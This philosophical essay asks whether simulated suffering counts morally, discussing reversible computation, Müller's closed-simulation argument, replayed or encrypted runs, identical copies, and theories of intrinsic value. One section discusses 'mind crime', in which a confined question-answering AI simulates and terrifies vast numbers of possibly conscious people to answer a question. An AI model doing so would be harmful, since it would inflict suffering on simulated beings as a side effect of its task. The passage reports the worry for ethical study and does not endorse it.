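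Reaction times would not settle which explanation is right. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people told to press a button on seeing red would press about equally fast whether or not a green spot followed. That suggests they were conscious of the red spot before the green one appeared, as the Orwellian explanation implies, but a defender of the Stalinesque explanation can say that they began to press unconsciously. Both explanations fit everything the person could report and everything an experimenter could measure, so Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the difference between them is only verbal.

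Dennett and Kinsbourne don't extend this conclusion to longer periods. They write that the distinction between what someone experienced and what they later remember works "unproblematically" on everyday time scales. They say we would all agree that a guest didn't see a woman in a hat at Sunday's party if a surgeon implanted the memory of her on Monday. By the same reasoning, if she had been at the party and the surgeon removed the guest's memory of her, the guest would still have seen her. Dennett's mixture of curare and an amnestic is troubling only because there is a fact about what the patient felt before she forgot it.

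The distinction fails over short periods because neural signals take up to several hundred milliseconds to spread and settle. Within that window, the order in which they arrive somewhere doesn't determine the order of experience. But by the end of an hour, the victim's early pain has already influenced what she said, remembered and feared, so it has met the theory's condition for awareness. There might be no fact about whether she felt what reached her brain in the last half-second before the restoration. That half-second is 1/7,200 of the hour, so if *e* = 100 for the hour, about 0.014 is in doubt.

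If a run simulated only 200 milliseconds of torture, there might be no answer to whether anybody felt anything. The relevant duration is simulated time. A fast computer could simulate an hour of torture in a second, but the simulated neurons would still go through an hour's worth of steps, each influencing the next.

Dennett and Kinsbourne also say that being able to report an event is normally enough to show that a person experienced it, but that a person can experience an event without being able to report it later. Someone asked the next day, they say, may no longer have any account to give.

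### Running the torture backwards

A computer can undo a process more thoroughly than any drug can. In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson explores the possibility that a simulation contains no experience if a computer can exactly undo it. If that is true, some simulated torture that is later erased is harmless because nobody feels it.

A computation is reversible if its state after each step determines its state before that step. Flipping a bit is reversible, but resetting it to 0 isn't, because the bit could have been 0 or 1 before. A quantum computer works with superpositions, combinations of alternatives that can interfere with each other. Decoherence happens when information about these alternatives spreads into the surroundings, for example when a photon bounces off the machine and flies away. The interference then disappears for all practical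 purposes, and restoring it would require collecting everything the information had reached.

Three bits are enough to show how exact reversal works. The first records whether the shock is on, the second whether the victim's pain centre is active, and the third whether she has a memory of it.

| Step | Shock | Pain | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip *pain* if *shock* is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
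| Flip *memory* if *pain* is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat the last flip | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeat the first flip | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is identical to the first, so the three bits are back in their starting state. Three bits feel nothing, but a program that simulated a whole brain could do the same with vastly more steps. Ordinary deletion sends the lost information out of the machine as heat, but an exact reversal would leave no trace of the victim's hour anywhere.

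Aaronson asks what the simulated brain experiences while the computation runs in reverse. The fourth row of the table is the same as the second, so if the state of the machine alone determines what the victim feels, she feels the pain again. An hour of torture and an hour of what Aaronson jokingly calls "untorture" would then give *e* = 200. If the reversal isn't a second experience, *e* = 100. If the two halves cancel and nobody experiences anything, *e* = 0.

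Under Aaronson's proposal, an experience that affected nothing could not be an experience, because a conscious system has to participate in the arrow of time. It must constantly amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting large-scale records as part of how it processes information. An ordinary laptop gives off heat and so produces plenty of decoherence, but someone could copy its voltage levels without damaging it and use the copy to predict what it will do. Aaronson says such a machine has a clean digital abstraction layer, which disqualifies it from being conscious. He thinks nobody knows whether brains have such a layer too.

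He describes the talk as for entertainment only, and he offers irreversibility as a necessary but not sufficient condition of consciousness. He has no argument from first principles that he finds convincing. The proposal appeals to him because it would dissolve several puzzles, such as whether a computer that runs a simulated brain three times to catch errors creates three minds. If brains turned out to have a digital layer, he would give up the proposal rather than conclude that people feel nothing.

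Even if the proposal is true, consciousness doesn't go together with downstream effects:

| Case | Affects later memories or decisions outside | Conscious on Aaronson's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Biosim, brain restored to the last synapse | no | yes |
| Pure sim on an ordinary computer, run deleted | no | no |
| Pure sim on an ordinary computer, run saved and studied | yes | no |
| Pure sim on a quantum computer, run exactly reversed | no | no |
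| The same, but someone copies out the answer first | yes | no |

The restored biosim counts as conscious because her body gave off heat and light during the hour, and some of that light is now travelling into space. Aaronson similarly argues that even if people burned every book and silenced every witness to a historical atrocity, the air, the soil and the departing light would still carry a record of it. Torturing the pure sim on an ordinary computer is harmless whether or not anyone deletes the run, because she feels nothing either way.

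The last row describes something an intelligence agency might want to do. In the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a commenter imagines a simulated mathematician whose proof the operators record before they reverse everything else. Another commenter objects that recording the proof is irreversible. It is, but if the run has only one possible answer, the operators can copy that answer and still undo the rest. An agency could therefore learn whether a simulated prisoner talks under torture and act on the result, even though on Aaronson's proposal the prisoner was never conscious.

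One reader of the talk called it cowardly to argue that torture is real only if there is evidence of it. Aaronson replied that his claim was narrower. If a supernova destroyed the Earth and no alien ever found a trace of humanity, human suffering would still have been real, because a record of it would remain in the universe's faintest light. The only cases in which he denies that there was suffering are those where the laws of physics rule out any record. Since he thinks nobody suffered in those cases, his proposal doesn't support the effects-required view, on which real suffering can fail to matter.

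Another reader pointed out that a reversible copy of a person interested in consciousness would still say it was conscious, for reasons that had nothing to do with whether it was. A functionalist would strongly endorse this objection, since the copy's states play the same roles as the original's. Aaronson compares the copy to a simple chatbot that claims to have feelings. He says one could expose it as a machine by running a second copy of its code and watching it give exactly the same answers. But that shows only that the copy is predictable, and someone would need a further reason to think that a predictable being can't be in pain.

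### Who decides whether she suffered?

Aaronson admits that his proposal might require looking billions of years ahead to be certain whether a system had met the condition, since until then its records might not have escaped for good. He doesn't think this is as bad as it sounds, because consciousness presumably plays no part in the fundamental laws of physics.

A case in the LessWrong thread makes this idea sound worse. A quantum computer simulates a person called Alice and a much larger store of blank memory called Alice's Room. As Alice thinks, she keeps discarding information into the Room, and if it filled up she would die of waste heat. After a while the computer makes a random quantum choice either to release the Room's contents into outer space, which makes the loss of information permanent, or to run Alice and the Room backwards to where they started. The same events have happened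 up to that moment in both cases, so the commenter calls it nonsense to say that Alice was conscious in one and not in the other.

Suppose Alice is in agony from noon until one o'clock, and a torturer, rather than chance, then chooses between two buttons that determine whether her agony leaves a permanent record. If an experience must leave such a record to count, his choice at one o'clock settles whether anybody suffered during the past hour. If she begged him at half past twelve to stop, he could truthfully tell her that she wasn't feeling anything, as long as he later pressed the button that left no record.

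Aaronson answered a similar case from a reader called wolfgang, in which a mirror either reflects escaping photons back into the computer or lets them go. He said that if anyone *could* have restored the original state, that is a clue that there was no consciousness, even if nobody did restore it. By this reasoning, Alice feels nothing whichever button the torturer presses. His choice no longer changes whether she suffered in the past, but her pain now depends on the design of the building. According to the commenter, Alice would operate in the same way if the Room had always stood open to space. By Aaronson's reasoning, her agony would be real in that Room but not in one with a door that somebody could have kept shut.

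Aaronson also accepts that if aliens could seal off the Earth as a closed quantum system without damaging anyone's brain, his proposal would imply that humans were never conscious, even if the aliens never came. Since he takes humans to be conscious, he would then consider the proposal refuted, but he doubts that aliens could do this.

The commenter suggests a different version, in which it matters only that Alice discards information into her immediate surroundings while she thinks, not what happens to that information later. This version still connects consciousness to the arrow of time, and it implies that Alice suffered even if the torturer reverses the run. By one o'clock, she has already had the effect it requires.

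Some people at the workshop where Aaronson spoke proposed making his view relative to the observer, so that people inside a simulation should regard each other as conscious but those who can copy and rewind them should not. Aaronson was happy with this. It would mean, however, that a simulated victim is right to think she is in agony and her torturer is right to think she isn't, with no further fact about which of them is correct.

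Aaronson also suggests that questions about who is conscious may be questions about what we should value. He arrived at the proposal partly by asking what it could mean to murder or torture something that can be restored from a backup. So citing the proposal to show that reversible torture is harmless relies on a moral judgement that helped motivate it. That judgement is also more plausible for killing than for torture, because a backup can restore a lost future but doesn't make an hour of pain any less painful.

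## Does running a simulation cut off from the world harm anyone?

Suppose engineers confine an AI system that can only answer questions to one machine, so that it cannot act on the world directly, and ask it how people behave in a fire. To answer accurately, the system might simulate people caught in a fire. If the simulated people are conscious, the system has terrified them, and it may also kill them when it ends the simulation. *Law without law* (Müller 2019), a paper on the foundations of physics, quotes a discussion of this worry. According to that discussion, such a system might have reason to simulate trillions of people, which would be an extreme form of "mind crime", in which the system does great harm merely by thinking.

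Müller argues that running a simulation is ethically unproblematic, even if it tortures somebody, as long as the simulation is closed, meaning that it takes in no information from the outside world once it has started. His argument depends on what goes into the simulation, not what comes out. It therefore differs from the effects-required view, though the two sound similar. On that view, an hour of agony doesn't count if it changes nothing outside the simulation.

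### Two probabilities of suffering

Müller's example is a simulated guinea pig. Let *x* be her present state, in which she is happily eating a piece of cabbage, and let *y* be a possible later state in which she is undergoing a painful medical procedure. He compares two probabilities:

- *P*_sim(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the program, having put the simulated guinea pig in state *x*, will put her in state *y*. If the program is deterministic and the procedure is part of it, this probability is 1.
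- *P*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that whoever is in state *x* will go on to experience state *y*.

Most people would assume that these are the same, since whoever is in the program feels what the program does to her. Müller thinks they can differ, and that only *P*(*y*|*x*) matters to the guinea pig. He considers it acceptable to run the simulation in either of two scenarios:

1. *P*(*y*|*x*) is close to 0 although *P*_sim(*y*|*x*) is high. The figure on the screen squeals, but whoever was in state *x* is almost certainly experiencing something else. Müller calls the figure a probabilistic zombie.
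2. Both probabilities are high, but *P*(*y*|*x*) would be just as high if nobody ran the simulation. The guinea pig suffers, but the people running the simulation are not the cause.

According to Müller, a closed simulation always falls under one of these. While the simulated guinea pig is still very simple, she is a probabilistic zombie. If the simulation runs long enough, the two probabilities converge and she really does face what the program simulates for her. But by then her future depends on the simulated world as a mathematical process, which has the same steps whether or not a computer carries them out. Müller compares running a closed simulation to watching a documentary about a war, which doesn't affect the soldiers in it. The program can use random numbers, as long as they don't carry information about the outside world.

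A simulation is open if outside information flows into it while it runs, for example because programmers keep intervening or talk to the guinea pig. In the long run, the simplest process that accounts for her states then includes both the program and the outside world. The programmers are part of that process, so their choices change *P*(*y*|*x*), and torturing her is a real mind crime. Müller adds that a flesh-and-blood guinea pig is a special case of an open simulation, with her brain as the hardware. His advice is "don't talk to your simulation", but to be nice to her if you do.

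### What the argument assumes

Müller now calls his theory algorithmic idealism. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026) gives its two current postulates. The first is that a person at any moment is a self state, an abstract pattern that determines everything there is to say about that person's past and future. The pattern has no location in a physical world, although brains and computers may represent it. The second is that a person moves from their current state to another at random, with the chances that a universal method of induction would assign. These are supposed to be real chances, not beliefs. In an example from *Law without law*, an insect walking over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is too simple to expect one.

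In the best-developed version of the theory, a state is a string of zeros and ones, and the method of induction is algorithmic probability. Imagine tossing a coin to write a random program for a universal computer. The algorithmic probability of a string is roughly the chance that the program's output begins with that string. Any particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2^−*n*, so a 10-bit program is about a million times as likely as a 30-bit one, and strings with short programs are much more probable than strings without. The chance that bit *b* comes next is

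*P*(*b*|*x*) = *P*(*xb*) / *P*(*x*),

where *xb* is the string *x* with *b* added at the end. For example, Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, notes that after a run of *n* ones, the chance of a zero falls roughly as 1/*n*.

This explains why a simple guinea pig would be a zombie. Suppose describing the simulated world and her place in it takes 1,000 bits, but writing out her present state takes only 100. A program that writes out her state and then continues in some arbitrary way has about 2^900 times the weight of the program that runs her world. Her world therefore has almost no influence on what she experiences next. As her memories accumulate, writing them out takes more bits, until the program that runs her world is the shorter way to produce them.

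The comparison with a documentary depends on the first postulate. Watching a war documentary doesn't harm the soldiers, because the war happened elsewhere, before anyone watched the film. The suffering in a closed simulation exists separately from the run only if an abstract process can contain suffering when nothing carries it out. Anyone who thinks that pain occurs only in working brains or computers will say that running the simulation creates the suffering.

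Without the postulates, little remains that bears on ethics. A short description of what happens in an open simulation may still have to mention the outside world, but that does not affect whether anyone inside is in pain. People who run a closed simulation can only start or stop it, whereas people who run an open one can also help or hurt the simulated person while it runs. But someone who starts a program knowing that it contains an hour of torture is no less responsible than someone who lights a fuse and walks away.

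Even someone who accepts the postulates has reasons for caution. The revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (Sienicki, 2026) separates the postulates from Müller's proved theorems and from the philosophical conclusions people draw. The 2024 version had sometimes treated proposed solutions as established results. Sienicki points out that a law about transitions between states does not assign anyone welfare or moral status, and that ending a run is not harmless just because its inhabitant may continue in some other way. The theorems also hold only for a version of the theory in which nobody forgets, since each new state is the old string with a bit added. That version cannot describe the biosim whose brain a machine restores after an hour of torture. Müller regards this as a defect and is working on a version that allows forgetting. McQueen, who believes in a fundamental physical world,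 disputes whether the theory is coherent.

A later example makes Müller's verdict harder to apply. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) imagines watching a simulated person called Charlie in a closed simulation and placing a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The figure on the screen is astonished. But what Charlie herself is likely to experience next depends only on her state before the rabbit appeared, and nothing in that state would lead anyone to predict a rabbit. So Charlie probably carries on in a world without one, and the figure on the screen now represents somebody else, whom Müller calls a changeling. For similar reasons, he denies that switching off a closed simulation kills the people in it.

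By the same reasoning, Charlie probably escapes harm if the operator sends in a torturer instead of a rabbit. This fits Müller's 2019 account of open simulations, in which the victim's chances come to depend on outsiders only after a long history of contact, and a little intervention may make no difference. Oddly, this means an operator who has never interfered before can torture the figure on the screen without hurting Charlie, but not after years of chatting to her.

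Charlie's escape also does little to excuse the torturer. Müller says that if Charlie was conscious, there is no reason to doubt that the changeling is too, and that she will feel like Charlie's legitimate successor. The torturer is therefore looking at someone in agony who remembers Charlie's whole life. Müller could reply that the changeling's agony also exists mathematically, whatever the operator does, but this will reassure only someone who already accepts the first postulate.

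### What goes in and what comes out

Müller's test is whether information enters the simulation, while the test on the effects-required view is whether the suffering has effects outside it. To compare the two tests, suppose a conscious simulated person is in severe pain in each of the following four cases.

- *Sealed run.* An automatic job simulates her and deletes everything, as in the case of the deleted hour.
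- *Question-answering system.* The simulation takes in nothing once it has started, but the system reports how she behaved in her terror, and people act on the report.
- *Roadside sensor.* Whenever a car passes a sensor outside, the simulated person receives a shock. Nobody looks at the results, and the computer deletes them.
- *Interrogation.* Someone outside talks to her, threatens her and remembers what she says.

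| Case | Information in | Effects out | Müller: does running it harm her? | Effects-required view: does her pain count? | Experience-based view: does her pain count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed run | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Question-answering system | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Roadside sensor | yes | no | yes, in the long run | no | yes |
| Interrogation | yes | yes | yes, in the long run | yes | yes |

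Müller and a defender of the effects-required view agree about the first and last cases but disagree about the other two. In the second case, which prompted the worry about mind crime, the system is excused on Müller's argument but generally not on the effects-required view. The exception is when the system outputs only how many simulated people left by the north exit and their fear made no difference to that number. Their suffering then had no effect outside the simulation, so it doesn't count on the effects-required view. In the third case, drivers who have never heard of the simulation shock someone by driving past. Müller's argument gives a reason to disconnect the sensor, but the effects-required view does not.

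The effects-required view and Müller's theory also differ on why the sealed run is acceptable. On the effects-required view, the run causes agony, but the agony doesn't count. On Müller's theory, if the simulated person is likely to suffer, her suffering can be as bad as anyone's, but running the program doesn't make it more likely. Someone could therefore accept both his theory and the experience-based view, giving full weight to *e*, the badness of the pain while it lasts, and still holding that running the program adds nothing to it. By the same reasoning, running a closed simulation of a paradise would do nobody any good.

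### Replaying a torture

If running a program does make a difference, we have to say which part of the machine's activity produces the suffering. A puzzle from an online discussion of brain emulation starts with something plainly wrong and moves in a few small steps to something that seems plainly innocent.

- **A.** Kidnappers torture a man and then restore his body and brain so that no trace remains.
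- **B.** They scan his brain and run a simulation of it being tortured for ten seconds, over and over again.
- **C.** They save every time step of the simulation to a disk. Later they load the saved steps into memory in order, each one overwriting the last.
- **D.** They do the same with an encrypted copy of the steps, having lost the key. The key is short, and only one way of decrypting the data makes sense.
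- **E.** They do the same again, but this time they have encrypted the steps with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data.

If each time step lasts a millisecond and takes up one byte for each of 120 trillion synapses, ten seconds of torture fill 1.2 billion billion bytes. In D, a 32-byte key might be enough to recover the recording. In E, the key has to be as long as the recording, and a different, equally long key would turn the same data into ten seconds of the man eating breakfast. Without the key, the data in E are no more a record of torture than of breakfast, and the computer is only writing random digits to memory.

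| Step | The computation | What outsiders could learn | The experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | moves from neurons to a computer | more, if they save the run | continues, if a simulated brain can feel |
| B to C | stops, because the computer only copies | no change | probably stops |
| C to D | no change | nothing in practice | no change |
| D to E | no change | nothing, even with unlimited computing power | no change |

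The best place to draw the line is between B and C. In B, each state of the simulated brain produces the next, so the burn leads to the pain and the pain leads to the scream. In C, the disk supplies every state, and if someone deleted the burn from it, the scream would still follow. If pain is defined partly by what it causes, as functionalists think, the replayed states lack something the originals had. The kidnappers tortured someone to make the recording, but they don't torture him again by playing it.

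A good objection to this answer involves two computers that go through the same electrical activity. One also has spare circuits that would have switched on if the torture had gone differently, but they never do. If a computation differs from a replay because of what would have happened in other circumstances, then these idle circuits could determine whether anybody was in pain, which is hard to believe. A defender of the line between B and C can reply that the line depends on what actually happened, since the earlier states in B caused the later ones. But philosophers often explain causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, so this reply may not solve the problem.

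If nobody outside is affected, the effects-required view implies that none of the five cases matters morally, so there is no need to distinguish between them. But this means giving up the conviction that A is wrong, which is where the puzzle starts. The experience-based view requires deciding where the experience stops. That is difficult, but encryption doesn't make it any harder, because the kidnappers are only copying data by the time they encrypt anything.

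### Computing on data that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them. For example, to have a computer add 2 and 3 without giving it either number, you could add a secret number, 7, to each and send it the results, 9 and 10. The computer returns their sum, 19, and you then subtract 7 twice to get 5. This toy scheme would be easy to break and can only add, but fully homomorphic schemes can carry out arbitrary computations, which in principle could include simulating a brain.

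Suppose the kidnappers destroy the secret key and then run the simulation in B this way for an hour, so nobody will ever be able to read the result. Each encrypted state still produces the next, unlike in D, where the computer only copies. If B contained agony, there is good reason to think this run does too.

Someone could deny it because nothing in the machine corresponds to a brain unless one applies the key. But suppose the key is written on a slip of paper, and a kidnapper burns it half an hour into the run. The machine continues exactly as before. If the man's simulated brain was in agony for the first half-hour, it is hard to believe that burning a piece of paper in another room relieved it. Burning the key removes any chance that outsiders will learn of the agony, which lowers its causal reach, *r*, but doesn't change *e*.

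Many of these schemes use a public key to encrypt data and a separate secret key to decrypt it. After the secret key is gone, anyone who has the public key and knows how the program works may still be able to feed new data into the simulation. Information can then go in but not come out, as with the roadside sensor. An accomplice who had second thoughts might send in an instruction to switch off the simulated man's pain, though she would never find out whether it had worked. On the experience-based view, she would still have a strong reason to send it. On the effects-required view, she would have none, because pain that can never affect anyone outside doesn't count.

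### Skipping the time steps

Whether a simulation has to go through every moment of an experience in order to produce it is the subject of *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a short story by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A djinn wants a human being to suffer over and over again, and it believes that the right computation is as good as the original. To be sure that it leaves nothing out, it simulates the human and the surroundings as a single quantum state and works out how that state changes, one time step after another. This is exhausting, until the djinn remembers a shortcut. It can write the state as a sum of states with definite energies:

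ψ(*t*) = Σ *c*ₙ e^(−*i E*ₙ*t*/ħ) φₙ

Here φₙ is a state with energy *E*ₙ, *c*ₙ is a complex number that gives its share in the starting state, and ħ is a constant of nature. Over time, each complex number only rotates. Finding the energies and the shares takes an enormous calculation, but the djinn can then plug in any time *t* and get the state at that moment without calculating earlier moments.

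The djinn starts to worry. If it calculates only a tenth of the time steps, does the human suffer a tenth as much? What if it calculates a single moment, at which the human remembers having suffered? Writing the state in terms of energies only changes its description, so perhaps the suffering began as soon as the djinn chose the starting state and the laws, before it calculated anything. Then the djinn accidentally imagines a slightly different state, in which the human is extremely happy. It is horrified that this may have created a great deal of happiness.

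The shortcut gives the same states as the slow method but computes them differently. The slow method computes the state at minute 30 from the state at minute 29, while the shortcut computes each directly from the formula. If pain requires one state to produce the next, as the replay case suggests, the djinn's shortcut may produce no suffering, however many moments it calculates. The memory of torture in the single moment would be like the false memory that a technician implants in someone who was never tortured.

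On Müller's theory, the djinn doesn't have to find the moment when its calculations create the suffering, because they never do. The human's agony and happiness both exist as mathematical processes before the djinn begins, so it can't get revenge by running a closed simulation. Aguirre's djinn, however, doubts that anything suffers in mathematics it hasn't computed. That doubt is a reason to reject Müller's first postulate, and with it his justification for running a closed simulation.

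### Identical copies

In B the kidnappers run the same ten seconds repeatedly. Is running them a thousand times a thousand times as bad as running them once?

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks the corresponding question about good lives. He imagines software that continues a terminally ill person's life after a brain scan. It runs unobserved on an isolated computer and has no effect on the rest of the world. Someone can either emulate one woman's life *N* times, identically, or emulate *N* different people once each. Kent uses "replication futility" for the claim that *N* identical lives are no better than one, and "replication inferiority" for the weaker claim that they are less good than *N* different lives. He finds it hard to see why it should matter whether the copies run at the same time or one after another.

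Kent assumes that a single such life is worth creating, even though it affects nothing outside the simulation. Someone who thinks that simulated happiness, like simulated suffering, matters only through its effects on the real world would disagree, and would assign no value to one life, *N* copies of it or *N* different lives.

Most of what Kent says in favour of replication inferiority doesn't carry over to suffering. He finds a universe with a billion identical emulations less interesting than one with a billion different individuals. He says that if he were promised an extra year of emulated life, he would be little more grateful to learn that it would be repeated exactly. And it may be unfair to give one person *N* lives and everyone else none. But variety doesn't make torture any better, and if fairness matters here, it seems worse for one person to bear *N* hours of it than for *N*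 people to bear one hour each.

Another of Kent's considerations does apply to pain. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, then perhaps identical runs are one experience realised many times, rather than many experiences. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues against this idea, which he calls Unification, and defends Duplication, the thesis that two brains in the same state have two experiences. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain to object to.

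Bostrom argues against Unification, the view that identical brain states produce only one experience, by considering an infinite universe. Chance would almost certainly produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere in it. If Unification were true, nobody could cause any pain, because every possible pain would already exist. Your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a series of states that a brain in a distant galaxy had already been through. Bostrom thinks it much more reasonable to conclude that copies of an experience are additional experiences.

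Müller's argument about closed simulations resembles the reasoning Bostrom rejects, but it relies on mathematics instead of an infinite universe. In both, the suffering exists anyway, so a new run adds none. Müller can still say that people hurt each other in ordinary life, because hitting someone in a shared world raises that person's chance of suffering. But for closed simulations, he accepts much the same conclusion that Bostrom finds absurd.

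Bostrom imagines splitting a computer in half lengthwise while it runs a conscious program, to work out when one experience becomes two. He first slides a thin sheet of insulation down the middle of every wire and component, then moves the halves apart. Before the insulation went in, current never crossed between the halves, but it could have if something had blocked its way. Afterwards, each half could compute something different if it received different input. Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in. By this test, *N* copies on separate computers have *N* experiences. The test has the same weakness as the appeal to idle circuits, because the insulation doesn't change how the current flows, only what would have happened under other conditions.

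Suppose each run has *e* = 100 and the kidnappers carry out 1,000 of them, leaving no trace. On the experience-based view, the total badness is 100,000 if Duplication is true and 100 if Unification is true. On the effects-required view, it is 0 in both cases. Someone who holds the experience-based view but gives Duplication only a 1% chance should still put the expected badness at 1,099, about eleven times that of a single run.

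Kent notes that one could also consistently accept that there are 1,000 experiences but deny that the last 999 make things any worse. This position implies that how bad an experience is can depend on whether the same experience occurs elsewhere, so its badness would be final without being intrinsic. The effects-required view also makes the badness of pain depend on something beyond the pain itself, and its defenders might welcome another view that does the same. But this position implies that the agony of the person in the second run doesn't count because someone else has already had it, which is no easier to accept than the claim that it doesn't count because nobody will remember it.

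Kent himself shows that replication futility would extend beyond exact copies. If an exact copy adds nothing, then a copy in which one pixel of the visual field is briefly a different shade should add almost nothing, and the same should hold for somewhat larger differences. He asks whether the life of one worker ant, cow or sheep is so different from the next. For pain, this would mean that a farmer who mistreats a thousand very similar sheep may do little more harm than one who mistreats a single sheep. If that is wrong, it is hard to see why, among a thousand tormented simulated people, removing the last small differences between them should make 999 of the torments harmless.

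## Does the view make moral status depend on the wrong thing?

The central objection to the effects-required view is that it makes the moral importance of simulated pain depend on the wrong sort of thing, such as whether someone copies the simulation's log. Suppose a simulated person is in agony on a computer that will delete the run at midnight. If an engineer copies the log to another machine before then, a colleague will read it next week and be upset. Otherwise, nobody will ever read it. The simulated person feels the same either way, but on this view her pain counts for its own sake if the engineer copies the log and not at all if he forgets.

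Strictly speaking, the view discounts the moral weight of simulated pain, which is different from denying moral status. That distinction holds for a biosim. If a machine restores a woman's brain after an hour of torture, she loses any claim based on that hour, but the rest of her life still counts. A pure sim in a deleted run has no life outside that run. If nothing that happens to her has downstream effects, then on this view none of her interests counts for its own sake, which is what it means to lack moral status. The view therefore makes her moral status depend on what the engineer remembers.

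### Existing quite alone

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for whether a thing is valuable in itself or only because of what surrounds it. A blog post, *British Ethical Theorists 0015* (2019), quotes his book *Ethics*, which defines a thing as intrinsically good if its existence would be good "even if it existed quite alone". Money fails this test because a universe containing only a banknote is no better than an empty one.

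Suppose a universe contains only a mind in agony, which ceases to exist after an hour, and nothing happens afterward. Most people would say this universe is worse than an empty one. With *e* = 100, its badness is 100 on the experience-based view. On the other two views its badness is 0, because the agony affects nothing else.

Moore held that most great goods and evils are complex wholes, such as the enjoyment of something beautiful, and he doubted that mere consciousness of pleasure is worth a great deal. But he thought that consciousness of intense pain may be a great evil by itself.

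The test also raises a problem for the effects-only view when it is applied to the effects themselves. A log file that existed alone in a universe would harm nobody, and neither would a stored memory that never came to mind. A night of panic would be bad even if it existed alone, but it is an experience. Anyone who counts it as bad for its own sake has to explain why real-world distress is bad in itself and simulated distress is not, given that somebody feels it in both cases.

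Intuitions about nearly empty universes may not be very reliable, because it is hard to picture the agony without picturing oneself watching it, and a witness's memory would be an effect of the agony. The blog post raises a more principled objection. According to desirism, the theory it favours, nothing has value in isolation, because the value of any state depends on how it relates to somebody's desires. But this doesn't help the effects-required view much. Even in a nearly empty universe, the mind in agony wants the agony to stop, and the agony frustrates that desire.

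### Value that depends on relations

A better reply is that Moore's test detects intrinsic value, but a defender of the effects-required view only has to claim that suffering is bad for its own sake. That badness might depend on something outside the suffering.

Philosophers long treated intrinsic and final value as the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* lists "in itself" and "for its own sake" among the traditional ways of describing intrinsic value. Korsgaard's *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) separates two questions: whether a thing has its value in itself or gets it from elsewhere, and whether people value it as an end or as a means. In one of her examples, people who want a mink coat won't exchange it for a plastic parka that keeps out the cold better, so they don't want it merely as a means. Yet the coat gets its value partly from elsewhere,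 because nobody would care about coats if human beings didn't get cold.

Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, suggests that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its instrumental value. His best-known example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen is no longer needed for that purpose, but one might reasonably think that the world would be poorer without it because of what it was used to do. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and, from the philosopher John O'Neill, a wilderness that no human has touched. They point out that the wilderness would keep its value even if nobody could ever visit it, so people don't value it only for the sake of visits.

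If any of these examples works, the effects-required view is coherent. Its defender can say that agony is bad for its own sake, provided it changes something outside the simulation.

The defender can hold that agony is bad because of how it feels, even though it is bad only where it has effects. Jonathan Dancy, whom Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss in a note, distinguishes the features that give a thing its value from other features that affect whether the first ones can do so. Similarly, a match lights because of the chemicals in its head, although it would not light without oxygen. This seems to me the best version of the view, since it still treats the feeling as what makes agony bad.

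Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the famous examples all fail. His argument about the pen runs as follows:

1. If the pen has final value, this is because it has instrumental value.
2. If the pen has instrumental value, this is because something else has value.
3. So if the pen has final value, this is because something else has value.

But if a thing has value because something else is valuable, its value is derivative, and on one common account final value cannot be derivative. Tucker says much the same about Diana's dress, which would not have the value it has if she had been a villain, so its value depends on the value of her life. He argues that the same problem arises if final value belongs to whatever it is fitting to care about for its own sake, or to whatever contributes directly to the value of the world. In his view, the pen and the dress have sentimental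 value rather than final value.

Tucker's argument creates a dilemma for the effects-required view, although he is not writing about pain. The view's defender must explain why agony counts only if it has effects. The defender might answer that the effects are themselves bad, for example because they ruin people's sleep. But then the badness of the agony derives from the badness of something else, so by Tucker's argument it is not final, and the defender has moved back towards the effects-only view. Alternatively, the defender might say that any effect is enough, whether good, bad or neutral. Tucker's argument doesn't apply to this answer, because the badness of the agony no longer depends on the value of anything else. But then it is mysterious why an effect that matters to nobody should make agony matter.

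### From dresses to pain

Even if objects can have final value because of their relations, it doesn't follow that the badness of pain depends on its relations too. A copy of Diana's dress lacks the connection to her that makes the original special, but a patient who is told she will forget her operation learns nothing about how it will feel.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen themselves think that someone can value the dress without thinking that its existence makes the world better, which makes the comparison with agony harder. The right response to such an object may be to cherish it or to keep people from destroying it. But people judge that the world would be better without agony. The example therefore gives little guidance on whether an hour of agony makes the world worse.

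The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) raises another question about keepsakes. They can matter for their own sake because they connect people to someone they love. But do people have reasons to act on a keepsake's behalf, or does it only add value to something larger, such as its owner's life? When someone is in agony, it is clear that people should act on the victim's behalf. Her claim to relief does not depend on anyone else's life, so it would be odd for it to lapse because everyone else's life stays the same.

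Korsgaard (2025) argues in *Natural History of the Good Selections* that everything good must be good for someone. If everything bad must likewise be bad for someone, then the badness of pain does depend on a relation between the pain and the person who has it. That relation holds during the hour, even if nobody outside remembers anything.

The defender can also restate the effects-required view so that it passes Moore's test. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider, and reject, the idea that the value of Diana's dress is the value of a state, the existence of a dress that belonged to Diana. Since that state includes the relation to Diana, its value could be intrinsic. *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties* gives a definition that could serve the same purpose. On that definition, a thing is valuable as an end if it has some property and it is good as an end that there be things with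 that property. A defender could then claim that the bad property is being agony with effects, not being agony. A universe containing only such agony and its effects would still be bad.

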